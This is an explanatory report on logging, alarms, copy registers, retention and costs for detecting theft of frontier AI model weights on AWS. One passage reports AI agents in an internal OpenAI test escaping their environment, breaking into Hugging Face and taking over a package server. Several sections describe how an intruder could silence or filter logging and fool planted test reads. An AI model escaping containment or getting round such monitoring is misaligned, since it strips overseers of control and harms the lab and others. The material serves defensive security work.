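An isolated archive protects the records it already holds very well. AWS's *Deleting a trail* confirms that deleting a trail leaves the delivered files in place, although deleting an organization trail removes it from every member account. Three of the seven event names in Amazon's catalogue entry relate to the copy in CloudWatch Logs, where an intruder can delete records or shorten how long AWS keeps them. Those changes don't affect the archive's copy, and write-once storage protects it even from an intruder with a stolen archive login.

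The archive does much less to keep new records coming. It stores whatever CloudTrail sends, which an intruder can change by stopping the trail, narrowing what it records or removing the account from the organization. To prevent this, the lab relies on its protection of the management account, its deny rules and its alarms.

A second trail can help, because an intruder would have to stop both to create a complete gap. AWS allows five trails in each Region, so a lab could have separate teams run two that deliver to different accounts. The second trail costs extra, particularly for data events, and it gives little protection if one administrator can edit both. It also can't record anything that CloudTrail misses, and if both are organization trails, neither will log an account after it leaves the organization.

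### Alarms for missing logs

An alarm on StopLogging works only if the lab anticipated that event and the event reaches the alarm. An alarm that goes off when expected records fail to arrive doesn't depend on either condition, and it detects gaps whether they are caused by an intruder, a faulty policy, an expired key or an outage at the provider.

It is hard to decide how long a gap between log files should be before it counts as suspicious. AWS says that CloudTrail delivers no log files if nobody makes any requests. An account in the middle of a training run almost always has requests, so 20 minutes without a file would justify an alarm. An unused account might produce no log files for days, so the lab can watch for its hourly digest files instead.

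It is harder to notice when an intruder turns off only part of the logging. If an intruder drops the data events for one bucket, log files still arrive on time, so the lab has to count records separately by account, Region, bucket and type of event. Checkpoint reads come in bursts, with thousands when a job restarts and perhaps none for hours afterwards, so a fixed minimum would cause many false alarms. Comparing the log with the job schedule works better. If a job restarted from a checkpoint at 14:00 and the log contains no reads of that checkpoint, something is wrong.

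AWS CloudTrail Insights learns the normal volume of requests and reports departures from it. But customers configure it on a trail, so it stops working when the trail does. The lab should run its alarm for missing logs from a separate security account, where a training administrator can't switch it off. GuardDuty looks for requests to disable alarms, among other evasive actions, which suggests that AWS expects intruders to try this.

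### Planted test events

To help distinguish a logging failure from an inactive account, the lab schedules a harmless action at a known time and checks that its record reaches the archive. If the record is missing, inactivity can't be the reason.

To test whether access to weights is logged, an operator should read a small dummy file in each checkpoint bucket. A test that only creates management events would pass even if data event logging were off. Each account and Region needs its own test, because a trail can fail in one and work in the others. If the trail covers only part of a bucket, the dummy file has to be in the same part as the checkpoints.

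Suppose the lab makes a test read every 10 minutes and allows 20 minutes for the record to arrive. If an intruder stops the trail just after one test, the next test runs 10 minutes later and the alarm goes off 20 minutes after that, so the longest delay is about 30 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy 2.25 terabytes in that time, which is enough for most models. Testing more often would help a little, but the lab would still have to wait for CloudTrail to deliver the record. The test is better at revealing that the log has a gap, and roughly when it began, than at stopping the theft.

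An intruder who knows about the test might leave logging on for the dummy file and switch it off for everything else. The lab can make this harder by giving the file an ordinary name, changing it often and varying the role that reads it. An alarm on any edit to the trail would still catch this change. The test can't reveal an unlogged interface, because it reads the dummy file through the normal route.

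The alarm also needs testing. Every few months, the lab could stop a test trail, or turn off data events for a bucket that contains only dummy files, and measure how long the security team takes to notice.

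## Which logs would a frontier lab need to reconstruct access to its weights?

A lab can have working alarms and an intact archive and still be unable to work out who copied a checkpoint, because the archive holds only the kinds of record that the lab chose to collect. Suppose that on a Monday a stranger offers a lab's newest model for sale. The lab's investigators need to find out:

1. which copies of the weights existed
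2. who or what read them
3. who, if anyone, approved the reading
4. where the data went afterwards
5. whether the records are complete enough to support the answers.

CloudTrail can identify who read a checkpoint fairly well while the checkpoint is in a storage bucket. Most of the other information about access comes from systems that the lab has to set up itself, and some of the gaps have no good remedy yet.

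### Following a checkpoint from creation to deletion

A checkpoint passes through several places, and a different system keeps the records in each. The table follows one on AWS.

| Stage | Relevant records | On by default? | What they omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training machines write the checkpoint to a bucket | Data events for uploads | No | Which program on the machine wrote it |
| Other jobs read it from the bucket | Data events for reads; records of key use | Reads, no; key use, yes, if the lab encrypts with its own key | The person or job behind a shared role |
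| A shared file system loads it | Data events for the load; a file-system log for later reads | No | Every later read, if there is no file-system log |
| A machine copies it to its own disk or memory | Host sensor | No | Much of what happens after an intruder takes over the machine |
| GPUs hold it while the model runs | Job schedule; Kubernetes audit log | Depends on the cluster | Reads of GPU memory |
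| Someone copies it for evaluation or serving | Data events for both buckets; management events for disk snapshots; approval records | Snapshots only | What the recipient does with the copy |
| Data leaves a machine | Network flow records | No | File names and contents |
| Someone deletes it | Data events for deletions; server access logs for automatic expiry | No | Whether other copies survive |

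A disk snapshot copies a whole disk, including any checkpoint on it, and its name may have nothing to do with the model. CloudTrail records by default when someone creates a snapshot or shares it with another account, but a lab that searches its logs only for checkpoint names could miss those records.

A deletion record is also weak evidence that a copy is gone, because a bucket that keeps old versions only hides a deleted file.

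### After the cluster loads the file

Hundreds of training machines may need the same checkpoint at once, so clusters often load it from the bucket into a faster shared file system. CloudTrail can record this load under the file system's identity, but it cannot record which jobs open the checkpoint afterwards. For example, the bucket's log might contain only one routine load on Monday, even if forty jobs and an attacker read the loaded copy during the week.

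Some file systems can fill part of this gap. Lustre, which is common on large clusters, can record each time someone opens a file, with a user number and the machine's address, but an administrator has to turn this on. The user number comes from the machine that sent the request, so an intruder with full control of that machine could probably use another person's number. If every container on the cluster runs under the same number, the log can't tell them apart. Managed versions of Lustre may not give customers this log, so a lab should check before relying on one.

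Once a machine has copied the checkpoint to its own disk, the lab needs a host sensor, a program that records which other programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. A host sensor usually records that a program opened a file, but not how much of the file it read. It can also miss traffic between training machines, which often send data from one machine's memory to another's without involving the operating system.

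Common logs don't record reads of GPU memory. The closest substitute is a list of the jobs that had access to each GPU at each time, which narrows down which ones could have read the weights but doesn't show what any of them did.

A lab that has no log of memory reads can compensate by restricting what programs can do with the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND based partly on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From SL3 upwards, even authorized staff can use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. A log of requests to these interfaces can partly replace the log of memory reads.

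Such an interface has to be narrow. RAND notes that if a function returns a single weight, someone could call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. Each log record would look harmless on its own, so the lab would have to add up what each identity received over months. RAND also acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging and interpretability (research into how a model works internally) give full access to the weights. A lab that wants its researchers to keep those tools has to accept weaker logs or move the work to an isolated network.

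*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that involves security staff from frontier labs. Weights would stay in enclaves that run only tested and signed code, with no interactive coding, so investigators would start from a short list of programs that could have read the weights. AI chips would also prove cryptographically which firmware they were running, and an intruder couldn't forge that proof just by taking over the host machine. According to the draft, current commercial chips don't yet meet all its requirements.

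### What key-use records add

If a lab encrypts its checkpoints with its own key, S3 must send Amazon's key service a request to decrypt each file before sending the file to a reader. These requests count as management events, so Event history may contain a partial record of who read the checkpoints, including the name of each file, even if the lab never turned on data events.

A lab can also check the storage log against its key-use records. If an intruder stops a trail from recording reads of the checkpoint bucket, the key service still records its own requests. If the key records include forty decryptions at 03:14 and the storage log has no matching reads, someone has probably tampered with the trail.

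Caching can remove most of this benefit. AWS's S3 Bucket Keys feature lets S3 reuse a temporary key for many files, which can cut requests to the key service by up to 99%. The remaining records identify the bucket but not the file. AWS makes at least one request for each requester, but it counts everyone who uses the same role with the same permissions as one requester. A thief with TrainingRole's credentials might therefore produce no key record, because S3 could reuse a legitimate job's temporary key.

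Bucket Keys make sense for buckets with millions of small files. A checkpoint consists of fairly few, very large files, so a lab could leave the feature off for its checkpoint buckets without producing an unmanageable number of records. A program that encrypts checkpoints itself can also keep keys in memory, which likewise reduces the number of records.

### Where the data went

A network flow record lists the two addresses in a connection, the number of bytes sent, and the start and end times. It doesn't include file names, so investigators have to use the size and timing to infer what was sent. If a machine reads a 215-gigabyte checkpoint and soon afterwards sends 216 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, they can be fairly confident that it sent the checkpoint. The match would be much weaker if a thief compressed the weights or sent them slowly.

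Copies within a cloud provider are harder to trace. Someone with the right permissions can have S3 copy a file from one bucket to another. The data never crosses the lab's network, so flow records omit the transfer and the lab depends on data events and key-use records. If a program on a training machine instead uploads the weights to an outsider's bucket with the outsider's credentials, the flow record identifies the destination only by an S3 address, which the lab's own jobs also contact all day. CloudTrail's network activity events can record requests that pass through a lab's private connection to AWS, but they are off by default.

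If logs are missing, investigators can still use a physical limit on outgoing data to calculate the most that could have left. No log can provide that upper bound after the fact. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years, and if ten days of logs were missing, investigators would know that at most 96 megabytes had left through that connection.

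RAND suggests that labs set the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because a model can still perform decently with only four bits per weight, and part of a model may be useful on its own. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt that work. Thiergart and colleagues make a physical limit central to their design, but concede that it could make training across several sites infeasible.

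### From a shared role to a person, job or AI agent

The record of the 03:14 read identifies only TrainingRole and a session. To find out who was behind it, an investigator has to join several logs:

1. The temporary key ID in the record leads to the request that opened the session, which should identify the machine.
2. The machine and the time lead to the job schedule, which shows what was running there.
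3. The job's ID leads to the Kubernetes audit log, which shows which account submitted the job and whether any account later opened a command session inside it.
4. The account leads to the sign-in records, which show the login, the device and the network address.
5. The job's approval number leads to the original request and the people who approved it.

Each step works only if the same identifier appears in both logs. If eight jobs were sharing the machine and the investigator has to match records by time alone, any of the eight could be responsible. Clusters also reuse names and network addresses, so the lab should log IDs that are never reused and keep a history of which machine had which address. Timestamps can also be wrong, because a host sensor may use the clock of a machine that the intruder controls.

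The simplest improvement is to give each job its own session instead of letting every program on a machine share one. Amazon's Kubernetes service can do this for each pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a job's containers, and can attach the pod's name to the session. The job launcher, which has the right information when the job starts, then does much of the work that investigators would otherwise have to do later.

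Amazon's managed Kubernetes service leaves the audit log off until the customer enables it. When someone opens a command session inside a running container, the log records who opened it and when, but not what they typed, so the host sensor has to record that.

AI agents make shared credentials a bigger problem. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research jobs shared one credential, by design, for an internal server that supplied software packages. If a server's log identified only that credential, investigators couldn't use it to tell which agent had made a request. OpenAI had considered poor attribution of a model's network activity a risk that its controls should address, and it removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July,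 after agents had taken over the server. As far as the report shows, the server didn't hold model weights, but a shared role for reading checkpoints would make it similarly hard to tell which agent had read them.

For an agent, the log should identify the model version, the run, the person or program that started it and any parent agent. The parent agent matters because, as OpenAI notes, its models can launch subagents and delegate work to them. A separate record of the agent's commands is also useful if the agent can't edit it. If a suspicious action matches no command in that record, someone may have stolen the agent's credential.

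Approval records show whether anyone meant a particular job to read a particular checkpoint. Access logs can't show this, and neither can TrainingRole's permissions, which may cover every checkpoint in the lab. At SL3, RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights. An investigator could then compare the copy with a dated approval instead of asking colleagues what they remember.

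### A register of every copy

Logs record events, and turning them into a list of existing copies takes a lot of work. The lab would have to start from the checkpoint's creation and follow every copy and deletion since, and one missing record could hide a copy. A register avoids this by listing the copies directly. Each entry should contain:

- the checkpoint's ID and a hash of its contents
- its model family and the checkpoint it came from
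- the location and the encryption key
- the owner, the purpose and the approval
- the planned deletion date and, later, evidence of deletion.

OpenAI's response to the July incident illustrates the need for such a list. OpenAI says that by July 23 its staff had locked down the weights of the affected family of research models and had reported shutting down all work involving the family. On July 29, OpenAI identified another checkpoint from the family and shut it down. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which suggests that it was still in use.

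OpenAI doesn't explain why it missed this checkpoint. It may have been an unlisted copy, or a listed one that nobody had linked to the affected family. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone stole it. OpenAI had strong reasons to find the family's running checkpoints quickly, so the delay is reasonable evidence that it had no complete, searchable list of them. A single search of an up-to-date register that recorded each checkpoint's parent should have found the missing one.

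The parent field also helps identify altered copies. A fine-tuned or compressed checkpoint has a different hash from the original, so a search for identical files would miss it. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running models derived from the main research model, which required it to know which models those were.

OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original locations and began rekeying them. OpenAI doesn't describe the rekeying, but changing keys can help a lab find stray copies. Once every registered job has switched to the new key, any attempt to use the old one must come from an unregistered job or copy. In 2023, Microsoft similarly treated any further use of a revoked signing key as a sign of the intruders. This method doesn't find copies that someone has already decrypted.

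A register is only useful if the lab keeps checking it. Under RAND's SL2, researchers may make untracked copies, but the lab must either prevent copies that break its security rules or search its network for them regularly. The search should cover disks, shared file systems, snapshots and backups as well as buckets, and may also need to cover laptops. In the talk *Security*, the task force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), mentioned that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

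One reasonable objection to a register is that it would show a thief where the lab's most valuable files are. Another is that researchers who copy checkpoints several times a day won't fill in a form each time. The lab can reduce both problems by limiting who can search the whole register and by having the copying tool create each entry automatically. If jobs can decrypt only registered copies, researchers also have a reason to use the tool. A register that depends on people remembering to update it could be worse than none, because investigators might rely on incomplete records.

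This approach suits weights better than secrets such as research ideas, because no register could list every copy of an idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lab can keep weights as separate files on central servers, but its research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### One theft reconstructed twice

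In this invented example, a lab hears on Monday, November 23, that someone is selling its model. The checkpoint is forty files totalling 215 gigabytes.

With full logs, the investigators start with the register, which lists copies in a bucket, on an evaluation cluster and on a test server. The file-system and host logs show no unexplained reads of the copies on the cluster and the test server. The bucket's log shows that a TrainingRole session named run-0412 read all forty files between 03:14 and 03:17 on Friday. Run-0412 was in the middle of training and had not restarted, so it should not have needed to load a checkpoint.

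The source address belongs to a gateway that 200 machines share, but the record of the session's creation identifies the machine as gpu-118. The Kubernetes audit log shows that at 03:09 an account belonging to agent-12, an AI agent that repairs failed jobs, opened a command session in the run's container. The agent's command record has no entry for that time. Sign-in records show that someone obtained the agent's credential at 03:07 through a contractor's login. The approval system has no request for a copy.

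The host sensor on gpu-118 recorded a program saving the forty files to disk, connecting to an outside address at 03:31 and deleting the files at 03:36. Flow records show 216 gigabytes going to that address. The log's digests are valid, nobody changed the trail's settings, and the archive contains both of the planted test reads, from 03:10 and 03:20.

The investigators can conclude that someone using the contractor's login very probably stole this checkpoint. They can't be certain the contractor did it, because a thief could have stolen the login. The outside address may also be only a relay.

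**With default settings**, the lab has no register of copies of its weights. It can list the files in its buckets, but not the copies on clusters and local disks. The 90-day history shows gpu-118 opening a session at 01:02, among hundreds of ordinary sessions from other machines, but it contains none of the forty reads. The lab used Amazon's default encryption, so it has no key-use records either.

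The one remaining clue is in the basic measurements that AWS keeps for each machine by default, which include outgoing network traffic in five-minute totals. These might show a jump of about 216 gigabytes from gpu-118 after 03:30, but not where the data went. Training machines exchange large amounts of data with one another, so the jump could easily look normal, and the investigators have no particular reason to examine that machine.

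| Question | Full logs | Defaults only |
|---|---|---|
| Which copies existed? | Three registered copies, plus a temporary one on gpu-118 | Files in buckets now; others unknown |
| Who or what read them? | A session that someone opened through a contractor's login | Unknown |
| Who approved it? | Nobody | Unknown |
| Where did the data go? | One outside address | Unknown; perhaps a jump in traffic |
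| Are the records complete? | Probably, for the bucket and that night | No; reads were never recorded |

The lab with default settings can't confirm or rule out that the theft took place in its systems. If TrainingRole could open sixty checkpoints, the lab has to assume the thief may have all sixty. It also can't tell which login to block, so the thief may still have access.

Adding data events would help most. The lab would learn which checkpoint the session read, when, and from which machine, and could limit its response accordingly. It still wouldn't know whether the files had left its cloud environment. Flow records would be the next most useful addition, followed by the Kubernetes audit log. Even without any of these logs, a lab that encrypted the files with its own key and didn't use Bucket Keys might find forty decryption records with the names of the files.

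### What rules and standards require

RAND's security levels contain the most specific published requirements for logging access to weights. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights still uses them and calls them "weight security levels". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI emphasizes the register more.

| | Log of access | Control of copies | Protection of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
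| RAND SL2 | All sensitive interactions, including direct access to weights | Prevent copies that break the rules, or search for them | Staff can add records but not edit them |
| RAND SL3 | Adds sampled manual review and automated detection of anomalies | A few central locations; several people approve each full copy | As SL2 |
| RAND SL4 | Adds an alert for any communication outside known behaviour | As SL3 | Hardware prevents editing |
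| EU code | Alerts for copies to unmanaged devices | Register of all devices and locations that store weights | Not specified |

RAND offers its security levels as benchmarks for comparison, not as a standard labs must meet. SL2 already calls for a log of direct access to weights. None of the three large clouds provides such a log by default. But SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The full log may therefore show that an employee took the weights but do little to prevent it.

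At SL3, RAND would allow only 20 people to make copies of the weights. Another 50 could have direct access on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on the weights with limited output. Some of RAND's experts wanted access restricted to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. A short list would help an investigator by limiting the number of suspects, even if the logs are poor.

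Better logging can't bring an ordinary cloud account up to the higher levels. SL3 requires machines that the lab doesn't share with other organizations, and RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet SL4. SL4 also requires hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs, such as a one-way data link, so S3 Object Lock wouldn't be enough.

In 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though some were well behind. Her estimate came from informal contact with the companies and is now 18 months old. It is also hard to reconcile with her remark about laptops, since SL2 allows weights only on servers.

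The SL5 draft isn't yet much help with logging, because its ten groups of controls leave out Audit and Accountability, the NIST family that includes AU-9. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately limited the draft to measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips, and they expect later versions to build on existing US government requirements. The draft does require two people to authorize operations on weights, which should produce an approval record. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also omits logging of reads from its six controls for weights in the deployment phase, which cover access, storage and encryption.

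The EU code is the clearest on registers. ASIS, an association of security professionals, confirms that the code calls for a secure internal register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. The code also asks labs to review at least every six months who and what may access the weights, and to install tools that detect intrusions. It counts a model that copies itself out of the lab as an insider threat. However, the security measures it lists don't include a log of every read, so a lab could know where its copies were without being able to show who had read them.

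Following the code is voluntary, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and labs can show in other ways that they meet the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The law firm BCLP notes that labs that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A lab with full logs could probably write a useful first report in that time, but one with default settings might not know what had happened.

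California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers. It doesn't prescribe any logs. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

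Labs' own commitments are more detailed in some areas. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. After the July incident, OpenAI promised a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems, covering identity, networks and changes to cloud settings. It is also adding host sensors and tools that detect unusually large outgoing transfers. Together these measures would supply much of the evidence in the invented case. OpenAI didn't mention a log of checkpoint reads or a register of copies in its published plan. It may have both and have chosen not to publish them, but the checkpoint it found on July 29 is a good reason to ask whether it keeps a register.

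## How much must be logged, for how long, and at what cost?

AWS charges for every data event it delivers, and each logged read is a data event. Logging every read of a model's weights costs little, because the weights are stored in a few very large files. Training data is often stored in billions of small files, and logging every read of those can cost hundreds of times as much per terabyte.

### The price of loading one checkpoint

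A model with one trillion parameters (weights) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Programs usually read large files in parts, and each part requires a separate request, which is logged as its own data event. With 64-megabyte parts, reading the whole model once produces 31,250 data events. If 1,000 machines each read the whole model, they produce 31.25 million.

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered to a bucket. At that price, logging one thief's download of the whole model would cost about three cents, and logging all 1,000 machines loading it would cost $31.

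The other costs depend on the size of the records. At 2 kilobytes per record, the size assumed in the table, the full load is about 58 gigabytes. CloudTrail compresses its log files, typically by a factor of 5 to 10 according to AWS, so the archive would store about 6 to 12 gigabytes.

| Cost | Rate | One load by 1,000 machines | One such load a day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | $0.10 per 100,000 events | $31 | $11,400 |
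| Storing each record for a year | $0.023 per gigabyte per month | $2 to $3 | $600 to $1,200 |
| Searching all the records once | $0.005 per gigabyte | 3 to 6 cents | $11 to $21 |
| Sending the records directly to CloudWatch Logs for alarms | $0.75 per gigabyte | $44 | $16,000 |

The storage and search rates are for CloudTrail Lake, Amazon's searchable store for these logs. AWS closed the service to new customers on May 31, 2026, according to CloudKeeper, which sells cloud cost management. A lab starting now would keep the files in S3 and search them with another tool, such as Amazon Athena, so the rates are only a rough guide to its costs.

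Recording is by far the archive's largest cost. At these rates, storing a record would take at least ten years to cost as much as recording it. Live alarms cost more than the whole archive, because AWS charges for them by the uncompressed gigabyte. The lab can save money by sending the alarm system only the records its alarms use, as long as the archive still receives everything.

Even with alarms on every record, the total is under $30,000 a year. Anthropic's deal with Lambda alone is worth $35 billion, so a frontier lab can't plausibly claim that logging reads of its weights is too expensive.

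The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. In many training runs, each machine loads only its own share of the model, which would greatly reduce the number of reads. But a program that reads in 8-megabyte parts produces eight times as many records, and a checkpoint that includes the data needed to resume training can be several times larger than the weights alone.

A second trail can cost much more than the first. AWS delivers one copy of management events free but charges $2.00 per 100,000 events for further copies, 20 times the rate for data events. If the lab encrypts its checkpoints with its own key and has turned off Bucket Keys, each read also produces a key-use record, which is a management event. Copying those records to a second trail would cost $625 for each full load. The lab could leave them out of the second trail or pay for the backup.

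On some clouds the main constraint is how fast events can be logged. Nebius's default limit is 1,000 events per second, so a load that produces 31.25 million events would have to last almost nine hours for Nebius to log all of them.

### Why training data costs more to log

Suppose the training data consists of 10 billion files of 100 kilobytes each, one petabyte in total. A job that reads every file once produces 10 billion data events, which cost $10,000 to record and another $14,000 to send to CloudWatch Logs. If the lab stored the same petabyte in large files and read it in 64-megabyte parts, recording the reads would cost $16.

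Researchers may read the data many times, and recording a hundred complete passes a year would cost $1 million. A frontier lab could afford that, but it would get less for its money than it does from logging access to weights, because most of the records would show a job reading a single image or web page, which would be a very small loss if stolen.

The lab can reduce the cost by packing small files into large ones, which many labs do anyway because it makes training faster. With 1,000 files in each package, recording a full pass costs $10. The log then shows only which package was read, which is usually enough to detect someone copying the whole collection. It isn't enough for medical records or other data where the lab may have to show who read a particular file, so those belong in a separate bucket with full logging.

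Writes to the training data should also be logged in full, because someone could change the files to make the model misbehave. Logging these writes is fairly cheap, since a lab typically writes each file once and reads it many times.

### What each filter hides

AWS's *Filtering data events by using advanced event selectors* describes how customers can limit data events to certain actions, certain resources, or only reads or only writes. A later addition lets them filter by the identity that made the request. Each filter saves money, but an intruder's requests leave no data event if the filter excludes them.

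| Filter | What it saves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Only the checkpoint bucket | Records of training data and temporary files | Reads of weights that someone has copied to another bucket |
| Only certain actions | Records of routine requests, such as checks on a file's size | Other actions that also move data |
| Only reads | Records of saved checkpoints | Deletions, overwriting and some copies |
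| Leave out a busy identity | Often most of the records | Anyone using that identity's credentials |

**Filtering by bucket** is the safest of these, provided that the lab lists the buckets to exclude and logs all the others. If it lists the buckets to include, a new bucket goes unlogged until someone adds it, and researchers often create new buckets. AWS suggests excluding the bucket that receives the trail's own logs so that the trail doesn't record its own deliveries. This also leaves reads of the archived logs unrecorded, so the lab should keep the key-use records for that bucket.

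The lab should record every action on a checkpoint bucket, because a filter on actions works only if whoever sets it up knows every action that can move a file. GetObject is the obvious one for weights, but S3 can also copy a file directly to another bucket, which is a separate action. A filter that keeps only reads may miss the copy too, because copying creates a file, which counts as a write.

Filtering by identity is the most dangerous choice for weights. AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail adds new advanced event selectors for data event logging* gives the example of excluding a role that a monitoring service uses for frequent requests. This is reasonable if the role can't read anything valuable. In a training account, however, the identity making the most requests is likely to be TrainingRole. Excluding it would remove nearly all the records and most of the cost, saving about $31 for each full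 load, but a thief with the role's credentials could then download every checkpoint without producing a data event.

An intruder who can view the organization trail from a member account may also be able to find out which bucket or role its filters exclude.

AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events, which show how often each resource was used and how many requests failed. AWS charges for them on top of the data events, at $0.03 per 100,000, so they don't save money. They may help with alarms, since a summary is quicker to check than a million records, but they don't help much with investigations. CISA warned in August 2026 that summaries can prove inadequate once an analyst starts to investigate, according to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026).

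### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Logs are useful to an investigator only if they go back to the start of the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for 14 days. Keeping 90 days of logs would therefore cover most cases.

A frontier lab should plan for intrusions that take longer to detect. The median stay was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days, according to Google Cloud, which owns Mandiant. It says that in many cases the victims' logs from the start of the intrusion had already expired, so investigators had trouble working out how the intruders got in.

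These figures may well be too low. An investigator can date an intrusion only from the earliest surviving evidence, so short log retention makes intrusions look shorter. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. In the Storm-0558 case, attackers probably stole Microsoft's signing key about two years before the theft was discovered.

A theft of weights could take even longer to notice, because the lab still has its own copy and the thief may never publish theirs. The Cyber Safety Review Board advises keeping logs for signing keys for as long as the key is in use plus at least two years, and a similar rule would suit weights. A lab would keep its logs until at least two years after the model is no longer valuable or dangerous in someone else's hands.

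Cost is a poor reason to keep records for less time. In the example of one full load a day, keeping each record for three years instead of one would add $1,200 to $2,300 for each year of records.

The lab should also keep the records that connect a session to a person for as long as it keeps the records of checkpoint reads. If the bucket's log goes back three years but the Kubernetes audit log and the job schedule go back only 90 days, an investigator looking at a two-year-old read will find TrainingRole and a machine, but not the job or the person behind the read.

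### Official retention rules in 2026

The best-known benchmark, the US government's memorandum M-21-31 of 2021, no longer applies. It required civilian agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. On AWS, this covered CloudTrail, network flow logs and S3's access logs, among others. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that congressional auditors found 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the memorandum as a whole.

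The White House budget office replaced it on May 22, 2026, with memorandum M-26-14. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) says that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12. Security staff can use searchable data immediately, while retrievable data may need some preparation first, such as being moved out of cold storage.

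| Guidance | Minimum retention | Status |
|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 (US, 2021) | 12 months active, then 18 months in cold storage, for most logs | Rescinded in May 2026 |
| M-26-14 (US, 2026) | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | In force for civilian agencies |
| Joint international guidance (2024) | No fixed period; depends on the risk | Advisory; refers readers to M-21-31 |
| Australian government security manual (December 2025) | Searchable for 12 months | Stricter than the new US rule |
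| NIST's guide to log management, SP 800-92 | No fixed period | Revision still a draft in November 2025 |

None of these binds a private AI lab, and the new US minimum of twelve months would be a poor target for one because it is about four weeks shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Vought's argument about cost is reasonable for an agency that has to keep logs from every printer and laptop, but it doesn't apply to a small set of records about a lab's most valuable files.

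The new memorandum is also inconsistent. Its baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but its table of maturity levels requires that only at the highest level, "Optimal". The deadlines require agencies to reach only the level below, where three months is enough. Some agencies may still have to keep logs for 30 months, because the memorandum leaves separate records schedules in place. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024) gives 30 months as the most common period in the Archives' own schedule. Cloud.gov, a hosting platform run by the US government, has already adopted the new limits in its *Retention policy*.

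*Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2024) comes from agencies in nine countries, including the US, Britain and Japan. It warns that default retention periods are often too short and that discovering an incident can take up to 18 months. It recommends keeping logs longest if they would help confirm an intrusion and its impact, as records of checkpoint reads would. Its list of details to record comes from M-21-31, a memorandum no longer in force, but the list is still sensible. The stricter 12-month rule is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system monitoring* (2025).

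NIST offers little guidance on retention. Its original guide dates from 2006, and *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft replacement, focuses on planning. NIST was still working through public comments on the draft, according to its web page *Log Management* (2021, last updated November 2025). The draft drew on M-21-31, so NIST may have to revise it again.

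CISA's new reference architecture, which explains how to meet M-26-14, is more useful to a lab. Zorz reports that it divides log data into what must be searchable, what must be retrievable, and what must be immutable because it may serve as evidence. It also warns against using a SIEM, a platform that collects and analyses security logs, as the only permanent record, because it may discard details as it processes each event. A lab can follow this advice by treating its write-once archive as the original and the SIEM as an expendable working copy.

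### Secrets and personal data in the logs

CloudTrail doesn't record the contents of files, but other logs can capture secrets by accident. The joint guidance recommends recording the commands that people run on each machine. These commands help investigators, but engineers sometimes type a password or access key as part of a command, and the log then contains a working credential. A Kubernetes audit log that keeps the full text of requests can also capture credentials.

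The lab can't delete a credential from a locked log, but it can make the credential useless by changing the password or revoking the key. The lab should do this anyway, because others may have seen the credential. A filter that removes likely secrets before records reach the archive also helps, but it may remove evidence too, and it has to run where an intruder can't edit it.

Personal data is harder to deal with, because nobody can revoke an employee's name or home network address. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, points to a tension with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which says organizations shouldn't keep personal data longer than necessary. The law sets no fixed period, so a lab can argue that it needs several years of records to investigate thefts that take years to surface. That argument is strong for records of who read the model weights, but much weaker for a log of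 every website an employee visited. The lab should settle the retention period with its lawyers before it locks any logs.

One partial solution is to keep names out of the locked records. The lab can put a staff number in the session name and keep the list that matches numbers to people in a separate system, where it can delete entries it no longer needs. An intruder who deleted the whole list would make the archive much less useful, so the list needs its own backup and two people to approve each deletion. Network addresses and working hours may still identify someone.

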